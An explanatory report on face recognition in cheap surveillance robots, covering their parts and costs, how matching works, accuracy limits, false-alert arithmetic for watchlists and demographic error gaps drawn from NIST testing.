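# Face recognition on low-cost surveillance robots: privacy and misuse

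## What is a low-cost surveillance robot, and how does it recognise a face?

A surveillance robot is a machine that carries a camera from place to place and sends what it films to a person or a computer. The cheapest are about the size of a toy car and run on a single-board computer (a complete computer on one small circuit board), usually a Raspberry Pi. Free software adds face recognition, which identifies whose face is in an image. This is harder than face detection, which only finds that a face is there.

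The 2025 preprint *Development of Surveillance Robot Based on Face Recognition* shows how few parts such a machine needs. Its robot, designed for factories and similar sites, has four motors, a USB camera, a Raspberry Pi 4, a battery for the wheels, a power bank for the computer and a motion sensor with a range of about seven metres. When the sensor detects somebody, the camera turns on, and the robot streams live video to a control room and takes photos. Software compares the face with a database of company staff. If it finds a match, the person's name appears on the operator's screen. If not, the screen shows "unknown", and the control room receives a notification and an email with the photo attached.

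An operator can then use a web page to drive the robot closer over Wi-Fi and get a better picture. The robot does not drive itself, and the team lists autonomous movement and obstacle avoidance as future work.

### Which robots recognise faces and which only film

Students and hobbyists have published a fair number of designs like the factory robot. *Facial Recognition Robot with Raspberry Pi and Blynk Control*, by vinay y.n, gives the parts list and full code for a robot that its owner steers from a phone app. The app shows an "Unknown Person" message when the robot sees an unfamiliar face. Builders can also buy a camera module with face recognition built in. The robot in *Design of a Smart Surveillance Robot Using HUSKYLENS AI Vision Sensor* (Sin, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses one, along with a second small camera for live video. The school robot in *A Low-Cost Iot-Based Autonomous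 Monitoring Robot For Educational Institutions* takes attendance by recognising faces and flags people who should not be there.

Other home-built robots film people without identifying them. Kavimandan, Mangal and Mehta (2025) built one that detects objects and responds to spoken commands, and they mention face recognition as a possible addition in *A Surveillance Based Interactive Robot*. The apartment patrol robot in *Performance Evaluation of an IoT-Enabled Mobile Robotic System for Smart Homes* checks whether a room is occupied but does not identify the occupants. These robots differ little from the factory robot, since the camera and computer are much the same and the recognition program that vinay y.n published is about a hundred lines of Python.

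Commercial robots also differ in whether they recognise faces. Amazon launched Astro, a wheeled home robot, in 2021 with an optional feature that learns the faces of the household. Sony's robot dog aibo uses a camera in its nose to tell its owners apart. Boston Dynamics sells its robot dog Spot to companies and police forces with cameras for walking and inspection but without face recognition, though buyers can attach their own sensors and run their own software. Starship's delivery robots use their cameras to navigate pavements.

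The advertised features of patrol robots vary by maker. In *A Surveillance Mobile Robot based on Low-Cost Embedded Computers*, Tharmalingam and Secco reviewed product pages from 2021 and found an SMP Robotics machine, weighing up to 185 kilograms, that came with face recognition at up to 50 metres. For a SuperDroid Robots patrol robot, they list all-round and infrared cameras and detection of people and number plates, but no face recognition. They also describe the Leo Rover, a remote-controlled vehicle that costs about £3,025 and has a front camera and a Raspberry Pi, so its owner could install the same free software that hobbyists use. These details come from sellers' descriptions that are now five years old, and the 50-metre range is the maker's figure, not a test result.

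### What one costs

The computer used to be the cheap part of a surveillance robot, but its price has risen. In October 2026 Raspberry Pi's co-founder, Upton (2026), announced in *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5* that the 2GB Pi 4 would cost $67.50 and the 2GB Pi 5 $77.50. The same Pi 4 cost $45 when it came out in 2019 (Sneddon, 2026, *A 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 now costs 50% more*). Prices have risen much faster for boards with more memory. The 8GB Pi 5 rose from $80 in November 2025 to $175 in April 2026 (Alderson, 2026, *Raspberry Pi confirms new pricing for popular single-board computers*), and the 16GB Pi 5 reached $385 in November 2026 (Upton, 2026, *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products*). Prices rose because memory chips became more expensive. In April 2026 Raspberry Pi reported that their price had risen seven-fold in a year.

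This matters less for a face-recognising robot, because face recognition needs little memory. Tyagi and Gaur (2025), in *SLAM-Based Navigation and Fault Resilience in a Surveillance Quadcopter*, built a camera drone around a Pi 4 and measured memory use of 65 megabytes for face recognition and 310 megabytes for a neural network that detects objects. A 2GB board has room for both. Even a 1GB board might be enough, and those have stayed at the prices listed in Neowin's *Raspberry Pi prices surge by up to $60*, $35 for the Pi 4 and $45 for the Pi 5.

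The factory robot's team calls it cost-effective but gives no prices. We can estimate the cost from what other builders paid in 2026. *LineMaster Pro* (2026) describes a complete small wheeled robot, without a camera, whose parts cost $28.50 from shops in Bangladesh. *An AI-IoT Based Smart Wheelchair with Gesture-Controlled Mobility* (2026) lists the parts of a prototype, including $13.11 for two cameras and $14.75 for a battery.

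| Part | Price | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4, 2GB | $67.50 | Upton |
| Wheeled base with its own small controller | $28.50 | *LineMaster Pro* |
| Battery for the computer | $14.75 | *An AI-IoT Based Smart Wheelchair with Gesture-Controlled Mobility* |
| One basic camera | $6.56 | half the price of the wheelchair's pair |
| **Total** | **$117.31** | |

A 1GB board brings the total down to about $85. *Reproducible Vision-Guided 6-DoF Robotic Manipulator with a Mixed Stepper-Driver Architecture* (2026) reports costs of $134.10 for a 4GB Pi 5 and $44.70 for an official camera, and using those better parts would raise the surveillance robot's total to about $222. The estimate is probably low because it leaves out the motion sensor, a memory card, cables and postage, and because it uses a line-following toy as the base, which is flimsier than four 12-volt motors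 on a metal frame. The reported total for the complete apartment patrol robot was about $187, including parts for switching household appliances and detecting gas leaks.

Tom's Hardware's *16GB Raspberry Pi 5 hiked to $385* reports that hobbyists are moving small projects to cheaper boards such as the ESP32, a chip with Wi-Fi that runs one small program instead of a full operating system. The wheelchair's builders paid under $4 each for their ESP32 boards.

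### From a face to a name

When an employee walks up to the factory robot, its software scans the camera image and draws a box around anything that looks like a face. It uses Dlib, a free library whose detector examines the direction in which brightness changes across each patch of the image and checks whether the pattern resembles a face seen from the front.

Most modern systems then align the face. They locate the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotate and scale the picture so that these points land in the same position. Without alignment, a tilted head can change the result as much as a different person would. Tyagi and Gaur left this step out to keep the computation light enough for a Pi 4. Their drone crops the face, converts it to greyscale and resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels, so it handles only faces that look straight at the camera.

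Next, a model turns the picture into a template, or embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the face. The library used in vinay y.n's robot produces 128 numbers per face. A good model produces similar lists for two photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people, even when the light or expression changes.

Enrolment means storing a person's template so that the system can recognise them later, and the set of stored templates is the gallery. A gallery of people somebody is looking for is called a watchlist. Enrolment on a hobby robot takes minutes. On vinay y.n's robot, the owner writes a name into a script, presses the space bar to take photos, and runs a second script that computes a template from each photo and saves all the templates in one file. The second script reads any image files in the folder, so photos from other sources would work too.

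To compare a new face with the gallery, many systems use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two templates *a* and *b*:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means the templates point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little similarity.

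Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the gallery holds templates for two employees, (2, 1, 2) for Ana and (2, 2, −1) for Ben. A new face gives (1, 2, 2). As vectors, all three have length 3.

- New face against Ana: (1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2) / 9 = 8/9, or 0.89.
- New face against Ben: (1×2 + 2×2 + 2×(−1)) / 9 = 4/9, or 0.44.

Ana is the better match, with a score of 0.89, but the software declares a match only if the score is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot identifies her as Ana. A stranger with the template (2, −2, 1) then arrives and scores 0.44 against Ana and −0.11 against Ben. Both scores are below 0.6, so the robot emails the photo to the control room. If the owner had set the threshold at 0.4, the robot would have greeted the stranger as Ana, and at 0.9 it would have reported Ana as an intruder.

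Some systems measure distance instead of similarity, so a match is a score below the threshold. The choice often makes no difference, because for templates scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × similarity, and both measures rank people in the same order. The threshold matters far more, but a hobbyist may never set it. The program by vinay y.n passes no threshold to the comparison function, so the robot uses the library author's default.

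The last step is the alert, where small programming decisions have large effects. The same program checks each video frame separately and raises the alarm as soon as one face in one frame fails to match, so a single blurred frame of the owner is enough to set it off.

### Older methods, small neural networks and what each board can run

Cheap robots still use decades-old techniques that run fast on weak processors. A Haar cascade, a face detector from the early 2000s, compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in an image, because eyes, for example, are usually darker than cheeks. It runs these checks in sequence and rejects a patch of the image as soon as one fails, so it spends almost no time on walls and floors.

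Eigenfaces, a way to make a template, is about a decade older. It treats a 128-by-128 picture as a list *x* of 16,384 brightness values, subtracts the average face μ of a training set, and keeps only the coordinates along the main directions *U* in which the training faces differ: *z* = *U*ᵀ(*x* − μ). The short list *z* is the template. Tyagi and Gaur match it to the enrolled person whose template is closest, after correcting the distance for directions in which faces vary a lot. In a sample frame from their drone, five enrolled people score between 84% and 93% and an unknown person scores 52%, a wide enough gap to set a threshold between them. The method's weakness is that a lamp on one side of the face also changes the brightness values.

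The factory robot's software instead counts how often particular shades of grey occur next to each other and computes statistics from the counts. It treats each statistic as a separate piece of evidence and combines them using Dempster–Shafer theory, a set of rules for pooling uncertain evidence. The software then selects the enrolled person with the strongest combined support. This rule always selects somebody, so the robot also needs a threshold to classify anyone as unknown.

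People designed all of these features by hand, whereas a neural network learns its own from large collections of labelled faces and is more reliable when pose and lighting change. Networks designed for phones and other small devices have made this affordable. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a review, covers a 2020 system that ran one small network for face detection and another for face recognition on a Raspberry Pi. Many builders also use quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that the model runs on weaker hardware, though this can reduce accuracy.

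Tyagi and Gaur give speeds for the Pi 4 and, for comparison, two boards with chips that accelerate neural networks. The Pi Zero W figure is from Tharmalingam and Secco, whose robot only takes a photo and sounds a buzzer when something moves.

| Board | Task | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi Zero W | Live video, no analysis | about 5 seconds behind |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | Face detection, Haar cascade | 5–10 frames a second |
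| Raspberry Pi 4 | Face recognition, eigenfaces | about 0.12 seconds a face |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | Object detection, small neural network | about 2 frames a second |
| Nvidia Jetson Nano | Object detection, small neural network | 10–15 frames a second |
| Google Coral | Object detection, small neural network | 18–20 frames a second |

The object-detection rows come from three different networks, none of which detects faces, so they give only a rough idea of how fast a face network would run. The older methods are clearly fast enough. A Pi 4 takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to find a face and another 0.12 to identify it, and in that time a person at walking pace covers less than half a metre. A network running at two frames a second takes half a second for detection alone, which is tolerable if the person stops in front of the robot but poor if they hurry past.

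These limits apply to on-device processing, where the robot analyses the images itself. Chen, Chao and Lu's fixed door camera works this way, sorting people into owners, guests and strangers. A robot can also send its video to a more powerful computer. Kavimandan and colleagues mounted one Pi 4 on the robot and used a second one elsewhere for the analysis, though a desktop PC could do the second one's job. A robot with a very cheap board can therefore use any face model that its owner's best computer can run, as long as the Wi-Fi connection is reliable.

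### Searching a gallery, and two ways to be wrong

A phone that unlocks by face makes a one-to-one comparison, checking the face against one claimed identity. A robot that meets somebody in a corridor has no claimed identity to check, so it must run a one-to-many search, comparing the face with everyone in the gallery.

Engineers measure the errors with two rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly classifies as matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that it wrongly classifies as non-matches. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate but raises the second, and lowering both requires a better model or better pictures.

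In one-to-many search, the chance of a false match grows with the number of people in the gallery. If each comparison with a stranger has a false match rate *f*, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a gallery of *N* people is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ. At a rate of one in a thousand, a stranger has about a 4% chance of matching someone on a staff of 40, and a 63% chance of matching someone on a watchlist of 1,000. Real comparisons are not fully independent, since some faces resemble many others, but the chance still rises with the size of the gallery. A robot also films people for many frames in a row and searches the gallery for each frame, which creates more chances for a false match.

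Who an error harms depends on what the gallery is for. On the factory robot, a false match lets an intruder through under an employee's name, and a false non-match sends an employee's photo to the guards. If the gallery is a watchlist, a false match flags an innocent passer-by, while a false non-match only makes the robot miss the person its owner is looking for. A threshold that suits one use can therefore be a bad choice for the other.

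### What wheels add to a camera

Everything described so far would also work on a wall-mounted camera, and the factory robot can serve as one by standing still. Its wheels let an operator drive it closer to a person for a better picture, whereas with a fixed camera the person decides how close to come. With a camera that spreads 640 pixels across a 60-degree view, a face about 16 centimetres wide fills about 18 pixels at five metres, too few for much detail, and 44 pixels at two metres.

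A small robot's low camera makes faces harder to detect, because simple detectors need a frontal view. A camera 20 centimetres above the floor and two metres from a standing adult's face looks up at it at more than 40 degrees, compared with about 16 degrees from five metres. A taller mast, such as the periscope that raises Astro's camera, solves the problem. The problem also disappears when the person is sitting down.

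A robot can also follow someone, though a person usually still has to steer the home-built machines. Tyagi and Gaur list automatic tracking as future work for their drone. Manual steering limits how many people can be followed at once, since each robot needs an operator for the whole pursuit.

Finally, a robot can enter places where nobody has installed a camera. The apartment robot patrols from room to room. Tharmalingam and Secco describe a remote-controlled security robot that weighs under four kilograms and gets into spaces people cannot easily reach. They programmed their own robot to turn left or right at random when it meets an obstacle, so that a person trying to avoid it cannot predict its path. People can avoid a fixed camera once they know where it points, but to avoid a robot like this they would have to keep checking where it is.

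## How accurate is face recognition on cheap moving hardware?

Builders of cheap face recognition systems usually report accuracies between 94% and 99%. Most of these figures come from small tests on people already enrolled in the system, so they are weak evidence of how a robot would respond to a stranger in a corridor.

The factory robot has the highest figure. *Development of Surveillance Robot Based on Face Recognition* claims 98.63% accuracy on the ORL set, which contains 400 greyscale photos of 40 people in ten poses each. That number seems to be 100 minus the method's equal error rate of 1.36%, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The paper also gives a recognition rate of 99.55%, because the software named the right person in 219 of 220 test photos. But the same results table lists 29 false negatives, and applying the paper's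 own formula to those counts gives 88%.

The face detector found no face in two of the 400 photos, and the team left both out of the results. A robot on patrol, however, can't check anyone whose face it fails to detect. Accuracy was 99.55% when the software had learned from six photos of each person, but fell to 75% when it had learned from only one. An owner who builds a watchlist may well have just one photo of each person.

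Pillai and Chellappan (2025), in *Face Recognition using Deep Learning for Real-time Intruder Detection*, tested live faces instead of a photo collection. Their intruder detector uses a Raspberry Pi 4 and a free neural network from the Dlib library, but it is a fixed camera, not a robot. They enrolled five people and presented each one to the camera 15 times. The software identified the person correctly in 72 of the 75 trials (96%), and all three errors involved the same person.

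Those three errors are more worrying than the 96% suggests. Pillai and Chellappan report that the software never labelled an enrolled person "unknown", so it must have given the fifth person somebody else's name. The software could have chosen any of four wrong names in each of the 75 trials, so three of 300 possible false matches occurred, a rate of about 1%. This estimate is very rough because all three errors involved one person. Even if the trials were independent, they would be consistent with a true accuracy from about 89% to 99%.

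### The missing strangers

Neither test measures how well the software distinguishes strangers from known people, which is the purpose of an intruder detector. All 40 people in the factory robot's test were already in its gallery, so the software only had to choose the right name. Both teams illustrate the alarm with a picture of an unfamiliar person, but neither reports how many strangers it tried or how many the software wrongly matched to someone in its gallery.

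This gap makes some good results hard to interpret. Indoors, Pillai and Chellappan's detector recognised enrolled people in sunglasses, a medical mask and even a balaclava. The network may be robust, or the threshold may be so loose that a stranger in a balaclava would also get a name. They kept the library's default threshold and did not test that case. They warn that enrolling more people makes false positives more likely. Because the system, as they also warn, cannot distinguish a live face from a still image, an intruder could pass as an employee by holding up a photo.

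Tyagi and Gaur report that their drone had 94.6% accuracy on 1,000 images of 20 people, with a false positive figure of 2.8% at the threshold they use. They do not say what the 2.8% is a percentage of. If it is the share of whole searches that go wrong, a stranger has a 2.8% chance of being matched to an enrolled person. If it is the share of single comparisons, a stranger compared with 20 enrolled people has a 43% chance, assuming the comparisons are independent. The drone would be fairly good at noticing strangers in the first case and nearly useless in the second. Tyagi and Gaur also say in one place that they measured accuracy on benchmark datasets and in another that they used indoor and outdoor test sequences, so it is unclear how much of it was achieved in flight.

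The drone's display also shows a percentage next to each name, such as 92.7%, which an owner could easily mistake for the chance that the name is right. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms from companies around the world. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores like this one are not probabilities and that each developer uses a different scale.

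### Angle, distance, light and movement

Face recognition works reliably within what Grother (2026) of NIST calls a "capture envelope" in *Face Recognition*, a set of limits on pose, lighting, blur, resolution and anything that covers the face. Grother's pose limits are narrow. The head should turn or tilt up or down no more than 5 degrees from straight ahead, and lean no more than 8 degrees to the side.

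A toy-sized robot almost always exceeds the 5-degree up-and-down limit. A camera 20 centimetres high and two metres from a standing adult, measured along the floor, looks up at the face at about 35 degrees. To stay within the limit, the robot would have to be about 16 metres away, where the face is fewer than six pixels wide in a 640-pixel-wide image with a 60-degree view. Driving closer adds pixels but makes the angle steeper. A sharper camera helps, and so does a mast, though at two metres the mast has to raise the camera to within about 17 centimetres of face height.

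The limited evidence on angle is consistent with this. Pillai and Chellappan's detector failed outdoors when the person faced upwards, which is roughly how somebody looking straight ahead appears to a camera near the floor. They recorded only a pass or fail for each condition, so this single failure doesn't show how often detection fails at that angle. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people as a cause of false non-matches. The height mismatch between a camera on a toy car and an adult's face is much larger.

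Bad lighting also causes false non-matches. According to NIST, underexposure causes them in dark-skinned people and overexposure in fair-skinned people, which is one reason error rates differ between groups. A fixed camera at a staff entrance can have a lamp beside it, but a robot may film the same employee in front of a bright window in the morning and in an unlit storeroom at night.

Movement blurs faces most in the dark, because the camera needs a longer exposure. Suppose somebody walks past at 1.4 metres a second, two metres from the same 640-pixel camera. With an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, the face moves almost five centimetres and smears across about 13 pixels, more than a quarter of its width. In bright light, with an exposure of a five-hundredth of a second, the smear is less than one pixel.

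Turning blurs the picture more than driving does. If the robot rotates at 90 degrees a second, an exposure of a thirtieth of a second smears the picture by about 29 pixels at any distance, and a face five metres away is 18 pixels wide. These figures are calculated, not measured. Tyagi and Gaur list motion blur and changing poses among their drone's limitations, but neither they nor the other two teams measured accuracy at different speeds, distances or light levels.

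Bad pictures can make a watchlist robot miss people and also match them to the wrong person. Grother shows that both error rates rise as a head turns away from the camera. In another of his examples, an image of 32 by 24 pixels gets a high similarity score against a picture of a different person. NIST says more cautiously that poor image quality in general can raise or lower false positives, depending on the algorithm.

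The cheapest way to reduce errors is to discard bad pictures before the software compares them. A builder can set a minimum face size, reject blurred frames and make the robot stop before it takes a photo. With these limits, the robot will miss some chances to identify people, and it may never check someone who doesn't stand still in good light.

### A stranger among 40 staff

A robot guarding a workplace with 40 enrolled employees might have a false match rate of 1%, roughly the figure from the Malaysian trials. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a stranger matches at least one employee, and so passes as staff, is 1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴⁰, or about 33%. The same system could still score 96% or more in a test on its own employees.

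The software can also make the opposite error and report an employee as an intruder. Suppose each of the 40 employees meets the robot five times a day, and the software fails to recognise them 2% of the time. The control room then gets four emails a day with an employee's photo and the word "unknown". Real intruders are rare in most workplaces, so nearly every alert will be about staff.

The owner can raise the threshold. If that cuts the false match rate to 0.1%, a stranger's chance of passing falls from 33% to 4%, but the software will also reject more employees. The increase depends on the algorithm. If false non-matches rose from 2% to 10%, the control room would get 20 photos of colleagues a day instead of four. Guards would probably start to ignore the photos, and could then miss an intruder the robot had correctly flagged.

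Growth brings the first problem back. With 200 employees instead of 40, the stricter threshold gives a stranger an 18% chance of matching somebody.

### Looking for a few faces in a crowd

Matching faces against a watchlist is harder, because almost everyone the robot sees is not on the list. Suppose a robot in a public place searches for 1,000 people, 2,000 people pass it each day, and its false match rate is 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. That rate is generous, because NIST sets algorithms to it when comparing them on high-quality frontal portraits, which a cheap robot will rarely get.

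For each passer-by who is not on the list, the chance of a false alert is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or just under 3%. With 2,000 such passers-by a day, that makes about 59 false alerts daily.

If one passer-by in 10,000 is on the list and the robot recognizes 90% of listed people, then on average 0.2 listed people pass each day and the robot recognizes 0.18, or one every five or six days. Only 0.3% of its roughly 59.3 daily alerts are correct. For each listed person the robot finds, more than 300 people who are not on the list trigger an alert, even though the software is wrong in only 3 of every 100,000 comparisons.

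The numbers depend heavily on the threshold. In this table, the share of listed people caught is an assumption for each row, and the other figures are calculated.

| False match rate | False alerts a day | Listed people caught (assumed) | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,264 | 97% | 0.015% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 59 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 70% | 6.5% |

The strictest setting misses three in ten listed people and most of its alerts are still wrong, though it looks far more usable than the other settings. To catch 90% of listed people and have half of its alerts be right, the robot would need a false match rate of about 1 in 11 million. The Malaysian trials suggest a rate of 1%, at which the robot would flag almost everyone who walked past.

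These numbers depend on the independence assumption and can be too high or too low if it fails. NIST points out that some algorithms do not search a gallery as a series of separate comparisons, and that some keep their false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. For those, the formula predicts too many false alerts.

Video, by contrast, can increase the number of false matches. The calculation assumes one search per person, but a robot may search ten frames of the same face. If the frames were independent, the number of people wrongly flagged would rise from 59 to about 518 a day. Frames taken a moment apart are very similar, so the real number would be somewhere in between. A builder can use the extra frames to reduce false alerts by requiring the same match in several of them, but the robot would then miss people who appear only briefly.

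Face recognition has produced false alerts in large numbers in real use. NIST cites the US Federal Trade Commission's finding that the system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid generated thousands of false matches. That system used fixed cameras in shops.

### Better software and a person who checks

Defenders of the technology can reply that the best algorithms do far better than this. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, while giving a false alert in one of every thousand searches. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had ranked first in most of NIST's one-to-many tests.

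Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with later photos. Ten algorithms tested in 2026 put the right portrait first even when the photo showed his head in full profile or tilted by 55 degrees. That tilt is steeper than the view from a toy-sized robot two metres away. The example covers only a selection of one man's photos, and some others he tried failed, but it shows that the best software can now recognise a face from a low camera.

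A cheap robot can use a leading face recognition algorithm by sending its video to a stronger computer. But Tyagi and Gaur's drone runs eigenfaces, a method from 1991, and the Malaysian detector runs a reduced version of a 2016 network design. Grother shows how much an algorithm's age matters with two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched the photos strongly, and two from 2014 failed to match them. An owner who wants the accuracy of a leading algorithm has to obtain one, and results from free hobby software do not show how accurate a leading one would be.

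Image quality is a bigger obstacle. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates mostly to excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Critics still say that NIST's images are too good to represent real use. In its 2025 reply, NIST concedes that it lacks images with some kinds of defect, but argues that high false positive rates appear even with good portraits. The reply answers the suspicion that NIST hides false matches by using good photos, but gives no error rate for a blurred face seen from the floor.

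Even with the NEC result, most alerts would be wrong when listed people are this rare. At one false alert per thousand searches, 2,000 passers-by a day would produce two false alerts and 0.2 correct ones, so about 9% of alerts would be correct. The real share could be considerably higher, because NIST's largest mugshot searches involve 12 million people and false alerts usually become rarer as the gallery shrinks. A leading algorithm with good pictures and a short watchlist might produce very few false alerts. That expectation is reasonable for a fixed camera at a well-lit gate, but much weaker for a small robot in a crowd.

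The other reply is that an alert is only a suggestion, which a person can check. NIST (2019) found that a person had to decide in at least 5% of images, because the similarity scores were too weak to separate true matches from false ones.

NIST gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, the casino gets about five false alerts a day. Its staff can deal with each by taking more photos, comparing the faces themselves, and looking at the visitor's car and companions.

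Whether the owner of a cheap robot can do the same check depends on who is in the gallery. Intruder alerts are easy to check, because somebody who works with 40 people, or lives with three, recognises them at a glance, even in a poor photo. An operator can also drive the robot closer for a better photo. When the software mistakes an intruder for an employee, however, the robot sends no alert, so nobody has anything to check unless they happen to be watching the screen.

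Watchlist alerts are much harder to check, because the reviewer has to compare two photos of a stranger, and the software has already selected them for looking alike. In the example with 59 false alerts a day, suppose the reviewer rejects 90% of the false alerts and confirms 90% of the correct ones. The reviewer still wrongly confirms about six innocent people a day as matches, and only 2.7% of the confirmed alerts are right. Rejecting 99% of the false alerts would raise that share to about 22%.

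The checks would take an hour a day at a minute each, spread over the whole time the robot is running. Casinos pay people to do this. But the owner of a home-built robot gets a phone notification, perhaps while at work or asleep, and the person in the photo has usually walked on by the time the owner opens it.

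## Does it make more mistakes for some groups than for others?

Most face recognition software makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Tests on 40 people, like the one of the factory robot, are too small to show this, so the evidence comes from large photo collections and simulated video, not from moving robots.

NIST separates false non-matches from false matches because they have different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on the picture. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms on four US government photo collections and found that the group with the most false non-matches changed with the quality of the photos. In police mugshots, taken with equipment set up to suit all races, white and African American people had the lowest rates. In border-crossing photos, which officers take quickly in worse conditions,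 rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. A cheap robot's pictures are usually even worse, so the factory robot would probably send more emails reporting dark-skinned employees as intruders.

False match rates differ between groups even in excellent photos. Grother's team found the fewest false matches among Eastern Europeans and the most among East Asians and people from West and East Africa, with rates differing by up to a hundredfold between countries. One likely reason is that the software's training images included few people from some groups. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, so the gap depends at least partly on how developers build the software.

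### How large the gap is

To compare groups, NIST tests each algorithm on pairs of high-quality portraits showing two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and counts how often it declares a match. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which its records do not include. It sets one threshold per algorithm for all groups, so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall are false matches. Real systems also use a single threshold, because they usually cannot adjust it for the person in the picture.

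In NIST's December 2025 slides, an algorithm from Innovatrics has a false match rate of about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. The rate is about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women up to age 20 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, which is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men.

NIST also found a gap of this kind in its 2022 report. According to Verihubs' *NIST Face Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells identity checks, the error rate at the same threshold was 1 in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over. The examples cover different age groups and perhaps different algorithms, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

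Some leading algorithms do much better. Paravision's *A Critical Choice* reproduces NIST's results for the 25 algorithms with the fewest false non-matches. Paravision, which sells one of them, ranks the algorithms by their false match rate for the group where that rate is highest, and its own product comes first on that measure.

| Algorithm | False match rate, worst-off group | Worst-off group | False non-match rate, everyone |
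|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | 1 in 1,163 | Eastern European men, 12–20 | 0.19% |
| Toshiba | 1 in 228 | West African women, 65–99 | 0.17% |
| Recognito | 1 in 53 | West African women, 65–99 | 0.13% |
| Intema | 1 in 48 | West African women, 65–99 | 0.15% |

For 24 of the 25 algorithms, the false match rate is highest for West African women over 65. A low overall error rate doesn't guarantee a low rate for the worst-off group. Recognito's algorithm has the fewest false non-matches in the list but the third-highest false match rate for its worst-off group. These are all leading algorithms, so there is little reason to expect free hobby software to do better.

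The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* reports that, in the 2019 data, one of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1% for people from Somalia but only 0.07% for people from neighbouring Ethiopia. The association suspects labelling errors or differences in how the photos were taken. Such problems could distort the figure for any single country, but they do not easily explain a pattern that covers West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and that changes with where the software comes from.

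Differences between the sexes are smaller, but changing the threshold cannot fix them. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) found that the ArcFace model made more false matches and more false non-matches for women than for men, among Caucasian, African American and Asian people alike. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches for women but increase false non-matches.

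The closest evidence to a robot's view comes from *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (November 2026), which used simulated analogue, infrared and body-worn video of 4,991 computer-generated people. One system's false match rate for Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces was 2 to 2.5 times the average for all groups. In simulated security-camera stills, a single scale for converting that system's scores into strength of evidence overstated the evidence for matches between Afro-Caribbean faces and understated it for matches between European faces.

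The factor of 2.5 is smaller than NIST's figures, but that is not evidence that bad video narrows the gap. The factor compares each group with the average instead of the group with the lowest error rate, and it does not separate people by age or sex.

### The same watchlist with one group's error rate

A watchlist search multiplies these differences. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* extends the false alert formula so that each group can have its own rate. For a passer-by from group *i* who is not on the list, the chance of a false alert is:

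1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *f*ᵢⱼ)^*n*ⱼ

Here *f*ᵢⱼ is the false match rate between people from groups *i* and *j*, *n*ⱼ is the number of people from group *j* on the list, and ∏ means the terms for all groups are multiplied together.

With a watchlist of 1,000 people and a false-match rate of 3 in 100,000 for everyone, each passer-by has just under a 3% chance of triggering a false alert. If the robot runs the Innovatrics algorithm and five of the 1,000 are Nigerian women over 65, another Nigerian woman of that age who walks past has a 6.8% chance of being mistaken for one of those five, not counting possible false matches with the other 995. If 50 such women are on the list, her chance is 50%. A Polish man aged 20 to 35 has a 0.3% chance of being mistaken for one of 50 men like him on the list.

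If 100 women from one group and 100 men from the other pass the robot every day, it wrongly flags about 50 of the women each day and about one of the men every three days. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent and that the images are portraits of much higher quality than a robot takes.

The number of people from each group on the list matters as much as the error rate, so changing the list can change which group is at a disadvantage. In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021), false matches were almost four times as likely between two women as between two men. When men made up 75% of the list, both sexes had nearly the same chance of a false alert, and at 90%, men had a higher chance. In a hypothetical example from NIST, women's false match rate is 100 times men's. Even with 20,000 women and 80,000 men on the list, about 18% of searches for women who are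 not on it produce a false alert, compared with 0.8% for men.

The gap between groups depends heavily on the algorithm. In one NIST test, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false alerts per search as Eastern European women with one algorithm, while with another, no group had more than three times as many as any other. Part of the 200-fold gap arose because the gallery held more East Asian women (94,115) than Eastern European women (27,994). Adjusting for this leaves a gap of about 60-fold.

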